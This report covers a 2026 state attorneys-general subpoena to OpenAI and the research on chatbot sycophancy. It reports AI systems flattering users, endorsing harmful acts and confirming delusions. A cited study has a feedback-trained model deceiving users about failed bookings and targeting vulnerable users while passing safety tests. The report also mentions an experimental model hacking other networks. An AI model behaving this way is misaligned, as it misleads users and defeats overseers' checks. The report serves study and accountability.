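# Sycophancy and User Engagement in the State Attorneys General's 2026 Subpoena to OpenAI

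## The June 2026 subpoena and how such investigations work

On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served a subpoena on OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. She acted for a coalition of states that had opened a joint investigation into the company. A subpoena is a legally enforceable demand for documents or testimony. A state attorney general (a US state's chief legal officer) can issue one before any lawsuit exists and without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* (2026), the June subpoena is meant to gather information and is not a finding of wrongdoing.

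The demand covers much of OpenAI's business, from advertising to health data. Two of its subjects are sycophancy and user engagement, or how much people use ChatGPT. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by agreeing, flattering or validating, at the expense of accuracy or their interests. For example, a sycophantic chatbot might praise a user's plan to leave a steady job and sell candles at a loss. The trade-press article *OpenAI faces multistate regulatory probe and Florida lawsuit* defines it similarly, as a system putting agreement with the user's beliefs, expectations or mood ahead of accuracy and logic.

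The other subject is engagement, which means how often, how long and how intensively people use a product. The states also list retention, the share of users who come back after a given period, such as a day or a week. Sycophancy and engagement could be connected, since people may return more readily to a chatbot that praises them. Internal documents could help establish whether that happened with ChatGPT and whether OpenAI knew.

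### What New York asked for

The Wall Street Journal broke the story on the evening of 12 June, after its reporters had seen the subpoena. Goddard (2026), in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*, quotes the newspaper's list of subjects. Reworded slightly, it runs:

- advertising
- user engagement and user retention
- how the company handles consumer data and health data
- its activities involving minors and older people
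- deep learning models (the type of AI system on which ChatGPT runs)
- model sycophancy
- company policies

Reuters independently confirmed part of this. Its first story, *OpenAI under investigation by coalition of state attorneys general, WSJ reports* (Méndez, 2026), appeared at 7:32 that evening and warned that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. By 9:03, Reuters had a source who confirmed that New York's attorney general had sent the subpoena and who described nearly the same subjects, as reported in *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (Méndez and Seetharaman, 2026). The Reuters list omits sycophancy, so the only public evidence that the states asked about it is one newspaper's report, whose reporters had the document. That seems reliable enough to establish the topic, but it doesn't give the wording of the request, the period it covers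 or the models it names.

Some accounts include items that are not on the Journal's list. The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026) adds internal policies on safety testing before product releases. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users* adds whether ChatGPT's design encourages excessive use, citing only "reports". It is safer to treat both additions as guesses, though natural ones, about what "company policies" and "engagement" would mean in practice.

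OpenAI confirmed the subpoena. A spokesperson said the company would "take the concerns raised by state attorneys general seriously" and meant to "engage constructively" with their offices, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that the company said it was cooperating. OpenAI sent the Associated Press a longer statement, which Condon (2026) summarized in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*. In it, the company pointed to safeguards that direct people in difficulty to outside help, software that predicts a user's age, parental tools and a ban on advertising aimed at children. The published parts of these statements address children and people in distress but don't mention sycophancy or engagement.

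On Monday 8 June, four days before the subpoena, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public. In a confidential filing, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, reviews draft documents that the public cannot read. OpenAI said it announced the filing because it expected a leak, a statement Gizmodo quoted in its headline, *'We Expect It to Leak, So We're Just Announcing It'*. The same statement left the timing of the offering open. A source told Reuters that OpenAI might go public from September onwards, at a valuation of as much as $1 trillion. The Next Web reported that investors had valued it at $852 billion in a March funding round.

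Several headlines paired the two events, but their timing is weak evidence that one caused the other. Engadget's *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general* (2026) says it is unclear what prompted the investigation, and a group of state offices is unlikely to draft and agree on so broad a demand in four days. However, some attorneys general were already paying attention to the planned offering. In May a group of them asked the SEC to scrutinise OpenAI's offering documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering*. Their letter was about conflicts of interest and executives' dealings, not how ChatGPT talks to people.

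### Who is in the coalition

Neither side has published the subpoena or a list of the states behind it. The Next Web reported that OpenAI declined to say which states were involved. The Associated Press emailed a dozen attorneys general on Saturday 13 June to ask for details and had received no answer when Condon's story ran that afternoon.

Many headlines nevertheless give the number of attorneys general as 42. The earliest known use of that figure is in a story by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, which the Malaysian agency Bernama carried as *OpenAI Being Investigated By Coalition Of 42 Us State Attorneys General* (2026). Bernama's version is stamped 11:26 a.m. on 13 June, which would be shortly before midnight on 12 June in New York if the stamp is in Malaysian time. Anadolu credits the Journal for the news, but the passages of the Journal's story that Goddard quotes mention only "a coalition".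 Engadget's summary of the same story and both Reuters stories give no number, and the Associated Press wrote "several states".

TRT World's *OpenAI subpoenaed by 42 US states over business practices and user safety*, a longer version of the Anadolu story, also mentions "the 42 state attorneys general" who sent a warning letter to OpenAI and its competitors. That letter dates from December 2025, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) gives the same count for it. The Journal may have given the same number for both groups, or someone at Anadolu may have applied the letter's number to the subpoena and other outlets copied it. The second explanation seems somewhat likelier, because no report with its own source for the subpoena gives the figure. The Next Web repeats 42 without a list of members (and dates the Journal's report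 to the wrong day), while Tom's Hardware uses it only in the headline. The number may still be right, but nobody has publicly confirmed it. Even "42 attorneys general" need not mean 42 states, since the District of Columbia and the US territories also have attorneys general.

Sources also differ on which states lead the investigation. ConsumerAffairs names New York and California but gives no source. ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says* cites a New York Times report that New York and Colorado are among the leading states. The two accounts do not strictly contradict each other, since "among" leaves room for California, but the second is better sourced.

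Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, say that California's attorney general confirmed an ongoing investigation of OpenAI in reply to their public records request. Both belong to a coalition of nonprofits that campaigns on OpenAI's governance. They do not connect the investigation with the June subpoena. The investigation could just as easily concern OpenAI's corporate restructuring, which the attorney general approved on the condition that the foundation controlling the company continue to operate as a genuine nonprofit. California may belong to the coalition of attorneys general behind the subpoena, but there is no visible support for the claim that it leads that coalition.

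### What state attorneys general can do, and why they do it together

Every US state has an attorney general, and in most states voters elect one. The office represents the state in court. It can also investigate companies and sue them on the public's behalf, without waiting for an injured customer to bring a case.

A state attorney general's main tool against companies is consumer-protection law, the state statutes that forbid unfair or deceptive business practices. Deception, roughly, is a statement or omission likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase, such as a dealer describing a crashed car as accident-free. Unfairness covers serious harm that customers could not reasonably have avoided and that no benefit outweighs, even if the seller told no lie. The exact tests vary by state. Legislatures wrote these laws broadly to cover products not yet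 invented, so an attorney general can investigate a chatbot without a special statute on AI.

*OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, from the lawyer's newsletter theinnovationattorney, describes how states have run joint cases for decades. One attorney general's office coordinates, the members pool their fact-finding, and a single subpoena produces one body of evidence for all of them. The newsletter also cites a February 2025 analysis in which the National Association of Attorneys General identified consumer-protection, children's privacy and data-protection statutes as the main existing laws for AI products. It presents the June subpoena as an application of that analysis. The Journal's list of subjects fits this reading reasonably well, but nobody outside the investigation can check which statutes the subpoena cites.

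A joint investigation appeals to a small state because its consumer division might have only a handful of lawyers, too few to work through a technology company's records alone. The company can negotiate over one demand instead of dozens, but it ends up facing a much larger opponent. In August 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' social media use and resolved claims from nearly every state, according to an Associated Press story published by Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

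A state that joins a coalition can normally still act alone, and a state does not have to join one before it sues. Florida filed its own case against OpenAI on 1 June, eleven days before New York served the subpoena, and at least eight more states had suits under way by mid-October. There is no public list of the coalition's members, so outsiders cannot tell how many of those states belong to it.

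### From service to outcome: Alabama's subpoena as a model

New York's subpoena is unavailable, but Alabama has published one it sent to OpenAI, the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*, dated 20 August 2026. (A *subpoena duces tecum* is a demand to produce documents.) Alabama's subpoena concerns an incident in July 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to several computer networks and spent days hacking another AI company, Hugging Face. Alabama is investigating whether OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe broke the state's consumer-protection laws (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). None of the subpoena's 16 requests concerns sycophancy or engagement, but its form is probably close to New York's because both offices were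 investigating the same company and such demands follow a common pattern.

The process begins with service, the formal delivery of the demand. Alabama's lawyers sent theirs by certified mail to OpenAI's general counsel and set a deadline of 10 a.m. on 14 September, 25 days later. They defined "You" to cover six OpenAI entities, including the nonprofit foundation, as well as employees, officers, board members and corporate affiliates, so OpenAI cannot respond that a sister company holds the documents.

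Under the subpoena, OpenAI must also preserve anything that might be relevant, and tell the attorney general's office at once if it destroys or loses any of it. If a document no longer exists, the company must say who destroyed it, when, how and why. For most companies, this means turning off the automatic deletion of staff emails and chat messages.

The two sides' lawyers then usually negotiate. The deadlines and scope in a first demand are often opening positions, and the lawyers discuss whose files the company will search, for which dates and with which search terms. If they cannot agree, the company can ask a court to narrow the subpoena or set it aside, and the attorney general can ask a court to enforce it.

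OpenAI can withhold some material under privilege, the rule that protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients. Alabama requires OpenAI to list the type, date, subject, author and recipients of each document it withholds or redacts, and to state the basis for the claim. This list, called a privilege log, lets the state challenge doubtful claims, such as one covering a product discussion that someone copied to a lawyer in the hope of shielding it.

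Production means handing over everything else. Alabama wants earlier versions and drafts as well as final documents, with each page individually numbered. It also wants the metadata, which shows who wrote a file, whose computer it came from, and when it was created and last opened or changed. Investigators can use these details to work out who knew what, and when. An employee must then swear that the search was diligent and complete and that nobody has concealed or altered anything. After that, OpenAI should still hand over new material as it turns up.

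The attorneys general can then send further demands, take testimony, file suit, negotiate a settlement (typically money plus promises about future conduct) or close the matter, often without an announcement. They have no fixed timetable, and large cases are slow. States announced their joint investigation of Instagram's effect on young people in November 2021, most of them sued Meta in October 2023, and the settlement came almost three years later. The OpenAI investigation would reach court in 2028 on a similar schedule.

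### What requests on sycophancy and retention would probably reach

The wording of New York's requests is secret, so what follows is inference. Alabama's requests offer a pattern. They cover the people involved in an event, the documents about it, the safety measures in place, the written policies, and every employee who raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing, along with the documents on that concern.

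The same pattern applied to sycophancy would bring in:

- results of tests that measure how often a model endorses a user's false statement or praises poor work, and any score a model had to reach before release
- the written instructions for people who rate a model's answers during training, and any analysis of whether those raters favoured flattery
- records of decisions to release, change or withdraw a version of ChatGPT, including objections from staff
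- complaints from users about excessive agreement or praise

A request on engagement and retention would cover more ordinary business records, including daily or weekly counts of returning users, session lengths, managers' targets for product teams, and the results of A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compare their behaviour. Since the subpoena also includes minors and seniors, investigators would presumably want these figures by age group where OpenAI has them.

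The most valuable documents would be those that cover both sycophancy and user engagement. An example could be an A/B test in which a more flattering version of ChatGPT brought more people back the following week, along with an email thread in which managers discussed whether to release it. Those documents would bear on whether and how the company weighed its users' interests against its growth. To support a deception claim, investigators would also need to compare what OpenAI told its customers in advertising and published policies with what its staff had found, as recorded in test results and internal messages. This makes the other subjects on the Journal's list relevant.

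These records could also help OpenAI, since a request for all documents on a subject covers exculpatory ones too. They might show that flattery had little effect in tests on whether people came back, or that managers rejected some versions as too agreeable even though they scored well on retention.

### Since June

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that OpenAI has handed over documents under the June subpoena, or of a court fight, a settlement or a closed investigation. Little can be inferred from this, because companies produce documents to attorneys general in private and both sides often prefer to keep it that way. A serious dispute would be harder to hide, since one side would have to take it to a judge. Most likely, the lawyers are still negotiating or OpenAI is already producing documents.

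Attention has since moved to other state actions. The largest group is the October lawsuits by at least eight states, which chiefly allege that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults but also make accusations about rogue AI agents, as Fortune reported. Alabama's subpoena concerns the July intrusion, as does a letter in which a group of attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI about the breach. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office describes the letter in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Alabama subpoena and the letter differ in subject from the New York investigation, and there is no public sign that either is part of it.

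The IPO might have made some information public. The Next Web expected that OpenAI would have to disclose the investigation in its prospectus, the document that describes a company and its legal risks to potential investors. That is probably right for an investigation of this size, but outsiders can't read a confidentially filed draft until the company makes it public, which it must do before it starts marketing the shares. In July, Aguilar and Bracy urged the SEC to pause the offering or attach conditions to it until OpenAI disclosed more, although they were concerned with risks related to the foundation's control of the company. By September the offering had become less imminent. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told Fortune the company would not rush to go public.

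## How training on user approval makes a chatbot sycophantic

A chatbot such as ChatGPT starts as a language model trained to predict the next word across a huge body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant, so developers then put it through post-training. OpenAI described its version in a May 2025 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from ideal answers written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Much of the research on sycophancy concerns that scoring system, because the scores depend heavily on what people like.

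### RLHF step by step

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, a rater reads a prompt and two possible answers and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices.

They then use the choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. The usual formula, known as Bradley–Terry, ties the raters' choices to the gap between two scores:

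P(A beats B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two answers, and r(x, A) is the reward model's score for answer A. P(A beats B) is the probability that a rater prefers A. The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into that probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

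In the last step, developers train the chatbot to score highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as maximising

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model

The distance measures how far the chatbot's answers have drifted from those it gave before this stage, and the penalty keeps them from drifting too far in exchange for a higher score. The developers set the number β, and a larger β puts more weight on reward.

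These formulas don't measure whether an answer is true. The score r is fitted to predict the raters' choices, so if raters even slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, those answers score higher. Shapira and colleagues prove that under light training sycophancy rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones, and falls if they score lower. They suggest that raters might prefer agreement because a supportive answer can feel kinder or because they share the user's mistake. They also conjecture, but haven't tested, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, as with a thumbs-up button.

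Researchers tested how often reward models score agreeing with a user above correcting them. They took factual questions, added pressure from a mistaken user, and produced 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On the rest, the reward pushed towards correcting the user. RLHF's effect on sycophancy is therefore quite uneven and depends on the question as well as the raters.

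### A worked example

Suppose a user asks about leaving a steady job to sell candles at a loss. An honest answer points out the loss. It scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval. A flattering answer praises the user's courage and scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval. (All these numbers are invented.) If developers give approval a weight of w and quality a weight of 1 − w, the totals are:

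- honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w
- flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer wins when 0.6w is greater than 0.2, which means when w exceeds one third.

In the formula from Shapira and colleagues, training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(β × its lead in score). The last column below assumes that the model flattered 10% of the time before training and that β is 20.

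| Weight on approval (w) | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Flattery after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 2% |
| 1/3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 45% |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 97% |

A moderate change in the weight on user approval makes training produce flattery instead of removing it. This happens even if nobody asks for flattery and the honest answer always has the higher quality score.

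In real systems, the "quality" score usually comes from human ratings too, so it already contains some approval. Still, OpenAI's explanation of its faulty April 2025 update is close to the example. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which is equivalent to raising w. This weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", according to a passage quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

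### Early evidence from human ratings

Researchers had looked for this effect in commercial chatbots well before that update. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants: two versions of Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic (where most of the team worked), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2. They used four tasks:

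- They asked for comments on a maths solution, an argument or a poem. The assistants were more positive when the user claimed to like or to have written the text, and more negative when the user disliked it.
- They answered the assistant's reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.
- They added a hesitant wrong guess to a factual question. This cut accuracy by up to 27%, with Llama 2 the worst affected and GPT-4 the most robust.
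- They asked for an analysis of a famous poem but named the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the error, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

To look for a cause in the ratings, the team then had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model used those features to predict which answer the human rater had chosen, and it was right 71.3% of the time on pairs not used to train it. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. No single feature changed the probability that a rater would choose an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

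In the study, the reward model behind Claude 2 scored a sycophantic answer to a user's misconception above a truthful one 95% of the time. However, the truthful answer was a correction with no explanation, and the sycophantic one was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. When the truthful answer explained the error, it usually scored higher, though the sycophantic answer still scored higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Human raters also preferred the explained correction overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

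Training against the reward model also had mixed effects. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, biased feedback and repetition of users' mistakes both increased. But when the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from batches of up to 32, repetition of mistakes and agreement with wrong guesses both fell. They concluded that human preferences are probably part of the cause of sycophancy. The state Attorneys General (2025) cited this study in their December warning letter and wrote that RLHF "is known to encourage" answers that match users' beliefs over truthful ones. Their wording fits the study's main finding but is rather firmer than the detailed results.

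### Training directly on users' feedback

Paid raters usually judge strangers' conversations with a chatbot, and the advice doesn't affect them. Users' own clicks are cheaper to collect but riskier to train on. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained a small Llama model, which had already gone through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. Other language models played the users and supplied the labels.

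Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In therapy-style chats, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence when users wanted encouragement. When a flight booking failed, it learned to say the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip. In political chats, where it was already fairly sycophantic, it came to agree with even extreme views.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward bad advice, while the other 98% rewarded good advice. The model learned to tell the two groups apart from clues in the users' background descriptions. It encouraged the 2% in their harmful plans and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. The scoring explains this behavior, because a model can get the highest total only by giving each group what it rewards.

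A developer could easily miss such a model, because its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from those of the model before training. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model replaced its lies with subtler attempts to discourage the user.

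The experiment involved no real people and trained the model mainly on user feedback, whereas OpenAI combines several signals. It therefore shows what relying heavily on thumbs-up data can do, but doesn't establish what ChatGPT did. Results were similar with another family of models, including one more than three times as large.

### Approval is not the only cause

Some sycophancy is present before anyone rates a model's answers. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of small open models, from base model to finished product. Every base model shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable stranger. Models presumably learn this from text written by people, since professors are usually better sources.

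Giving way in conversation had a different origin. When the user objected to a correct answer without giving a reason, the base models mostly kept the answer, and every post-trained version dropped it more often than its base model did. But ratings may not always be the cause. In one family of models, the version right after supervised fine-tuning gave way the most, and later preference training reduced the problem. In another family, the problem grew at every stage.

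This seems to resolve an old disagreement about whether RLHF causes sycophancy, since earlier studies measured different behaviours and called them all sycophancy. It also means that removing thumbs-up data from training would not remove all sycophancy.

### Four kinds of sycophancy and how to measure them

Researchers use "sycophancy" to describe several behaviours. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreement with false claims, endorsement of conduct in personal conflicts, support for political views and failure to question how a user frames a problem. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sorts cases by whether the chatbot goes along with a claim, a judgment or an emotional state. These behaviours may also have separate mechanisms. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three proposed modes of sycophancy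 that looked much alike in the text. A classifier that read only the answers identified the mode 57.8% of the time, while the three were perfectly separable in the model's internal activity. A good score on one kind of sycophancy is therefore weak evidence about the others. Four kinds matter most to the states' investigation.

Sycophancy about facts is the easiest kind to measure because the questions have right answers. A tester either includes a wrong guess in the question or objects to a correct reply, then counts the errors. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) recounts an earlier test in which ten models changed 46% of their answers when asked only "are you sure?" Yao and colleagues replied to correct answers with "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong option, and their post-trained models switched on 61–100% of the questions. Those models are small, and larger commercial ones may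 do better. At a research conference in late 2026, a team from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M reported that chatbots could be made to accept that the Earth is flat if users kept pushing. The university added that AI companies had made substantial changes since the study, according to TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026).

These tests also give a perfect score to a model that never changes its answer, even if it ignores users who are right. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites evidence that the results change substantially when the user's view is phrased as a question instead of an assertion.

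Inflated praise for someone's work is harder to measure, because a poem has no correct review to compare it with. One method, used by Sharma and colleagues, is to keep the text the same and change only the user's stated attachment to it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) instead introduces a rating scale with three components, which people or AI graders can use. Models prompted to flatter scored higher on all three. But readers tended to view one component, excitement, favourably, so the scale counts some behaviour that users enjoy as sycophancy.

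A study published in *Science* in March 2026 tested 11 models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others, on real requests for personal advice. Human respondents had endorsed the user's behaviour 39% of the time. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) reports that the models did so 49 percentage points more often on average, which would be 88% of the time. English-language reports wrote "49% more often", which would be about 58%. Lee's reading is probably right, because the most agreeable model's rate of 94% was reported as 55 points above the human average.

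The same study used about 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where strangers judge personal disputes. It chose only posts where most readers had blamed the poster, yet the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of harmful or illegal acts. Reddit readers may be harsher than a friend would be, but that hardly explains why the models endorsed so many harmful or illegal acts.

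Anthropic reported much lower numbers for its own chatbot, Claude, in 2026. Its automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly. According to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it flagged sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap between 9% and 88%. Endorsing a user's conduct can be reasonable, and a company grading its own product has some reason to set a lenient standard.

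Confirmation of delusions is probably the hardest to test. A delusion can build over many messages, so testing with a single question reveals little. A better fit is a long scripted chat in which a simulated user's beliefs grow stranger and a grader checks whether the chatbot confirms them. The grader also has to separate sympathy from agreement. If a user believes that neighbours are spying on them, the chatbot can reasonably reply "that sounds frightening", but "you're right to suspect them" confirms the delusion. Anthropic's figure for spirituality may be loosely related, but most spiritual conversations don't involve delusion.

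Automatic graders assign many of these scores, and researchers have rarely checked them against what people perceive as flattery. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five main ways of measuring sycophancy and found that the research did not evaluate human perception. Since then, *The Social Sycophancy Scale* and *Are You Sure You're Sure?* have started to evaluate it.

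### The Washington Post's 47,000 conversations

The Washington Post tried to measure how often sycophancy occurs in everyday use, which laboratory tests can't show, by analysing 47,000 ChatGPT conversations preserved by the Internet Archive. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Has Problems Saying No* reports that the newspaper counted about 17,500 replies in which ChatGPT affirmed the user's beliefs with an opening such as "yes" or "correct". Such openings were about ten times as common as "no" or "wrong". In one chat, a user asked about the film *Monsters, Inc.* and a "global domination plan" by Google's parent company, and ChatGPT replied that the film disclosed a "corporate New World Order".

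The ten-to-one ratio is weaker evidence than it looks. People ask many questions to which the true answer is yes, and the analysis has no human comparison to show what ratio is normal. The sample contains only chats that users chose to share, and people may share the strangest or most flattering ones. Gizmodo adds that the chats probably predate OpenAI's attempts to reduce sycophancy. The examples show that ChatGPT sometimes confirmed real users' bizarre beliefs, but the analysis can't show how often this happened across all ChatGPT conversations, let alone how often it happens with the 2026 models.

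### Is sycophancy designed?

Critics often describe sycophancy as a design choice, and the word encourages that reading. Batzner and colleagues point out that it has traditionally meant calculated flattery for personal gain, which assumes a motive. A chatbot can flatter without one, so it is more useful to ask what its developer wanted and knew. Flattery would be an intended feature if managers sought it, for example to bring users back. It would be a foreseen side effect if they wanted higher ratings and went ahead knowing that flattery might come with them, and an unforeseen one if nobody at the company expected it.

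It is hard to argue that nobody foresaw the general tendency. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that in 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra described models that become "sycophants", and that Anthropic studied the behaviour in 2022. Sharma and colleagues published work on it in 2023. In November 2024, five months before OpenAI's faulty update, Williams and colleagues warned specifically about thumbs-up data. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called it risky to include such data at all, but only after the update.

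None of this proves what OpenAI's staff expected from a particular change. The company's remark that its main reward signal had been "holding sycophancy in check" could mean that staff knew of the danger beforehand or worked it out afterwards.

Public evidence gives weaker support to the claim that OpenAI intended the sycophancy. Williams and colleagues note that training for user satisfaction suits a developer's commercial interests, which provides a motive. But no public document shows OpenAI choosing flattery for its own sake. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". That explanation is convenient for OpenAI, but it also fits the experimental results on training for approval.

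The attorneys general wrote in their letter that heavy reliance on RLHF can make a model more sycophantic in ways "unintended by the developer". They also classed sycophantic outputs as dark patterns, meaning designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. The two positions are compatible if a company becomes responsible for a side effect by continuing to sell the product after learning of it. Shapira and colleagues derive one possible remedy, a penalty for answers that agree with a false belief, and cite earlier experiments in which a similar penalty worked.

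Sycophancy in general is therefore best described as a foreseen side effect, at least since 2023. An individual release could still fall into any of the three categories, depending on what OpenAI's staff had measured and discussed before launch.

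## The sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 and its aftermath

OpenAI's update of 25 April 2025 is the release with the most public evidence on these questions. It changed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published two accounts of what had gone wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a short post, appeared on 29 April, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May. Willison (2025), who had criticised the first as "relatively thin", compared the second to a good outage post-mortem, the report engineers write after a system fails. Both are still OpenAI's descriptions of its own mistake, and newspapers later obtained other parts of the story from employees.

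### What changed in training

OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. For each one, engineers tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined the promising ones into a single model. The candidate changes for the April update included better use of user feedback, improved memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations) and newer data. OpenAI wrote that each change "had looked beneficial individually" but the combination may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

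The main suspected cause is the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had a sensible reason for adding it, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong with the answer. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret because a user might click it for a correct answer or for a compliment. ChatGPT's memory feature may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

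OpenAI called this an "early assessment" and gave no figures for how much each change contributed. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation published that November (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), gives a simpler explanation. It reports that OpenAI's teams examined the update and found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The two explanations are compatible, and user approval is the leading cause in both.

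### What the tests showed before release

OpenAI put the updated model through four kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations test a model on fixed sets of prompts, covering maths, coding, chat and personality. The results "generally looked good". However, none of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy.
- Safety evaluations could block a release. They mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health, so a model that flattered well-meaning people could pass.
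- Expert testers, who are experienced staff, spent time chatting with the model. Some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about the change in tone and style. According to OpenAI, this hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.
- A/B tests gave the model to a small number of users and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between pairs of answers and their usage patterns. These users seemed to like it.

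OpenAI later conceded that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to reveal sycophancy. The tests were also circular, because they counted users' clicks and the update had trained the model partly on those same signals. A model that had learned to flatter would probably pass such a test because of the flattery. The offline evaluations didn't depend on approval in this way, but they didn't measure sycophancy. Only the expert testers had much chance of noticing the problem, and they had just an impression to set against the other tests' numbers.

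At the time of the update, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, the public guide to how its models should behave, ruled out constant flattery and agreement. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) pointed out this rule during the episode. OpenAI's researchers were already studying emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a chatbot imitates its user, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process.

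Managers then had to decide whether to hold back a model with good scores because a few experienced people had doubts about it. They released it "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". OpenAI has since said that decision was wrong.

### Release and withdrawal

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI expected users to find the change subtle, so it made little effort to explain it. The Decoder (2025) reported that OpenAI published no official changelog and promised only better memory, stronger science and maths, and a model that felt more "intuitive and effective". Sam Altman announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality", but admitted that it "glazes too much", slang for excessive praise.

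Complaints started at once. On 25 April, a user on X wrote that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately", and Altman agreed and promised a fix, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025). ("Lately" suggests that the user had noticed the problem before that day's release.) Over the weekend, people posted screenshots of ChatGPT's answers, including these:

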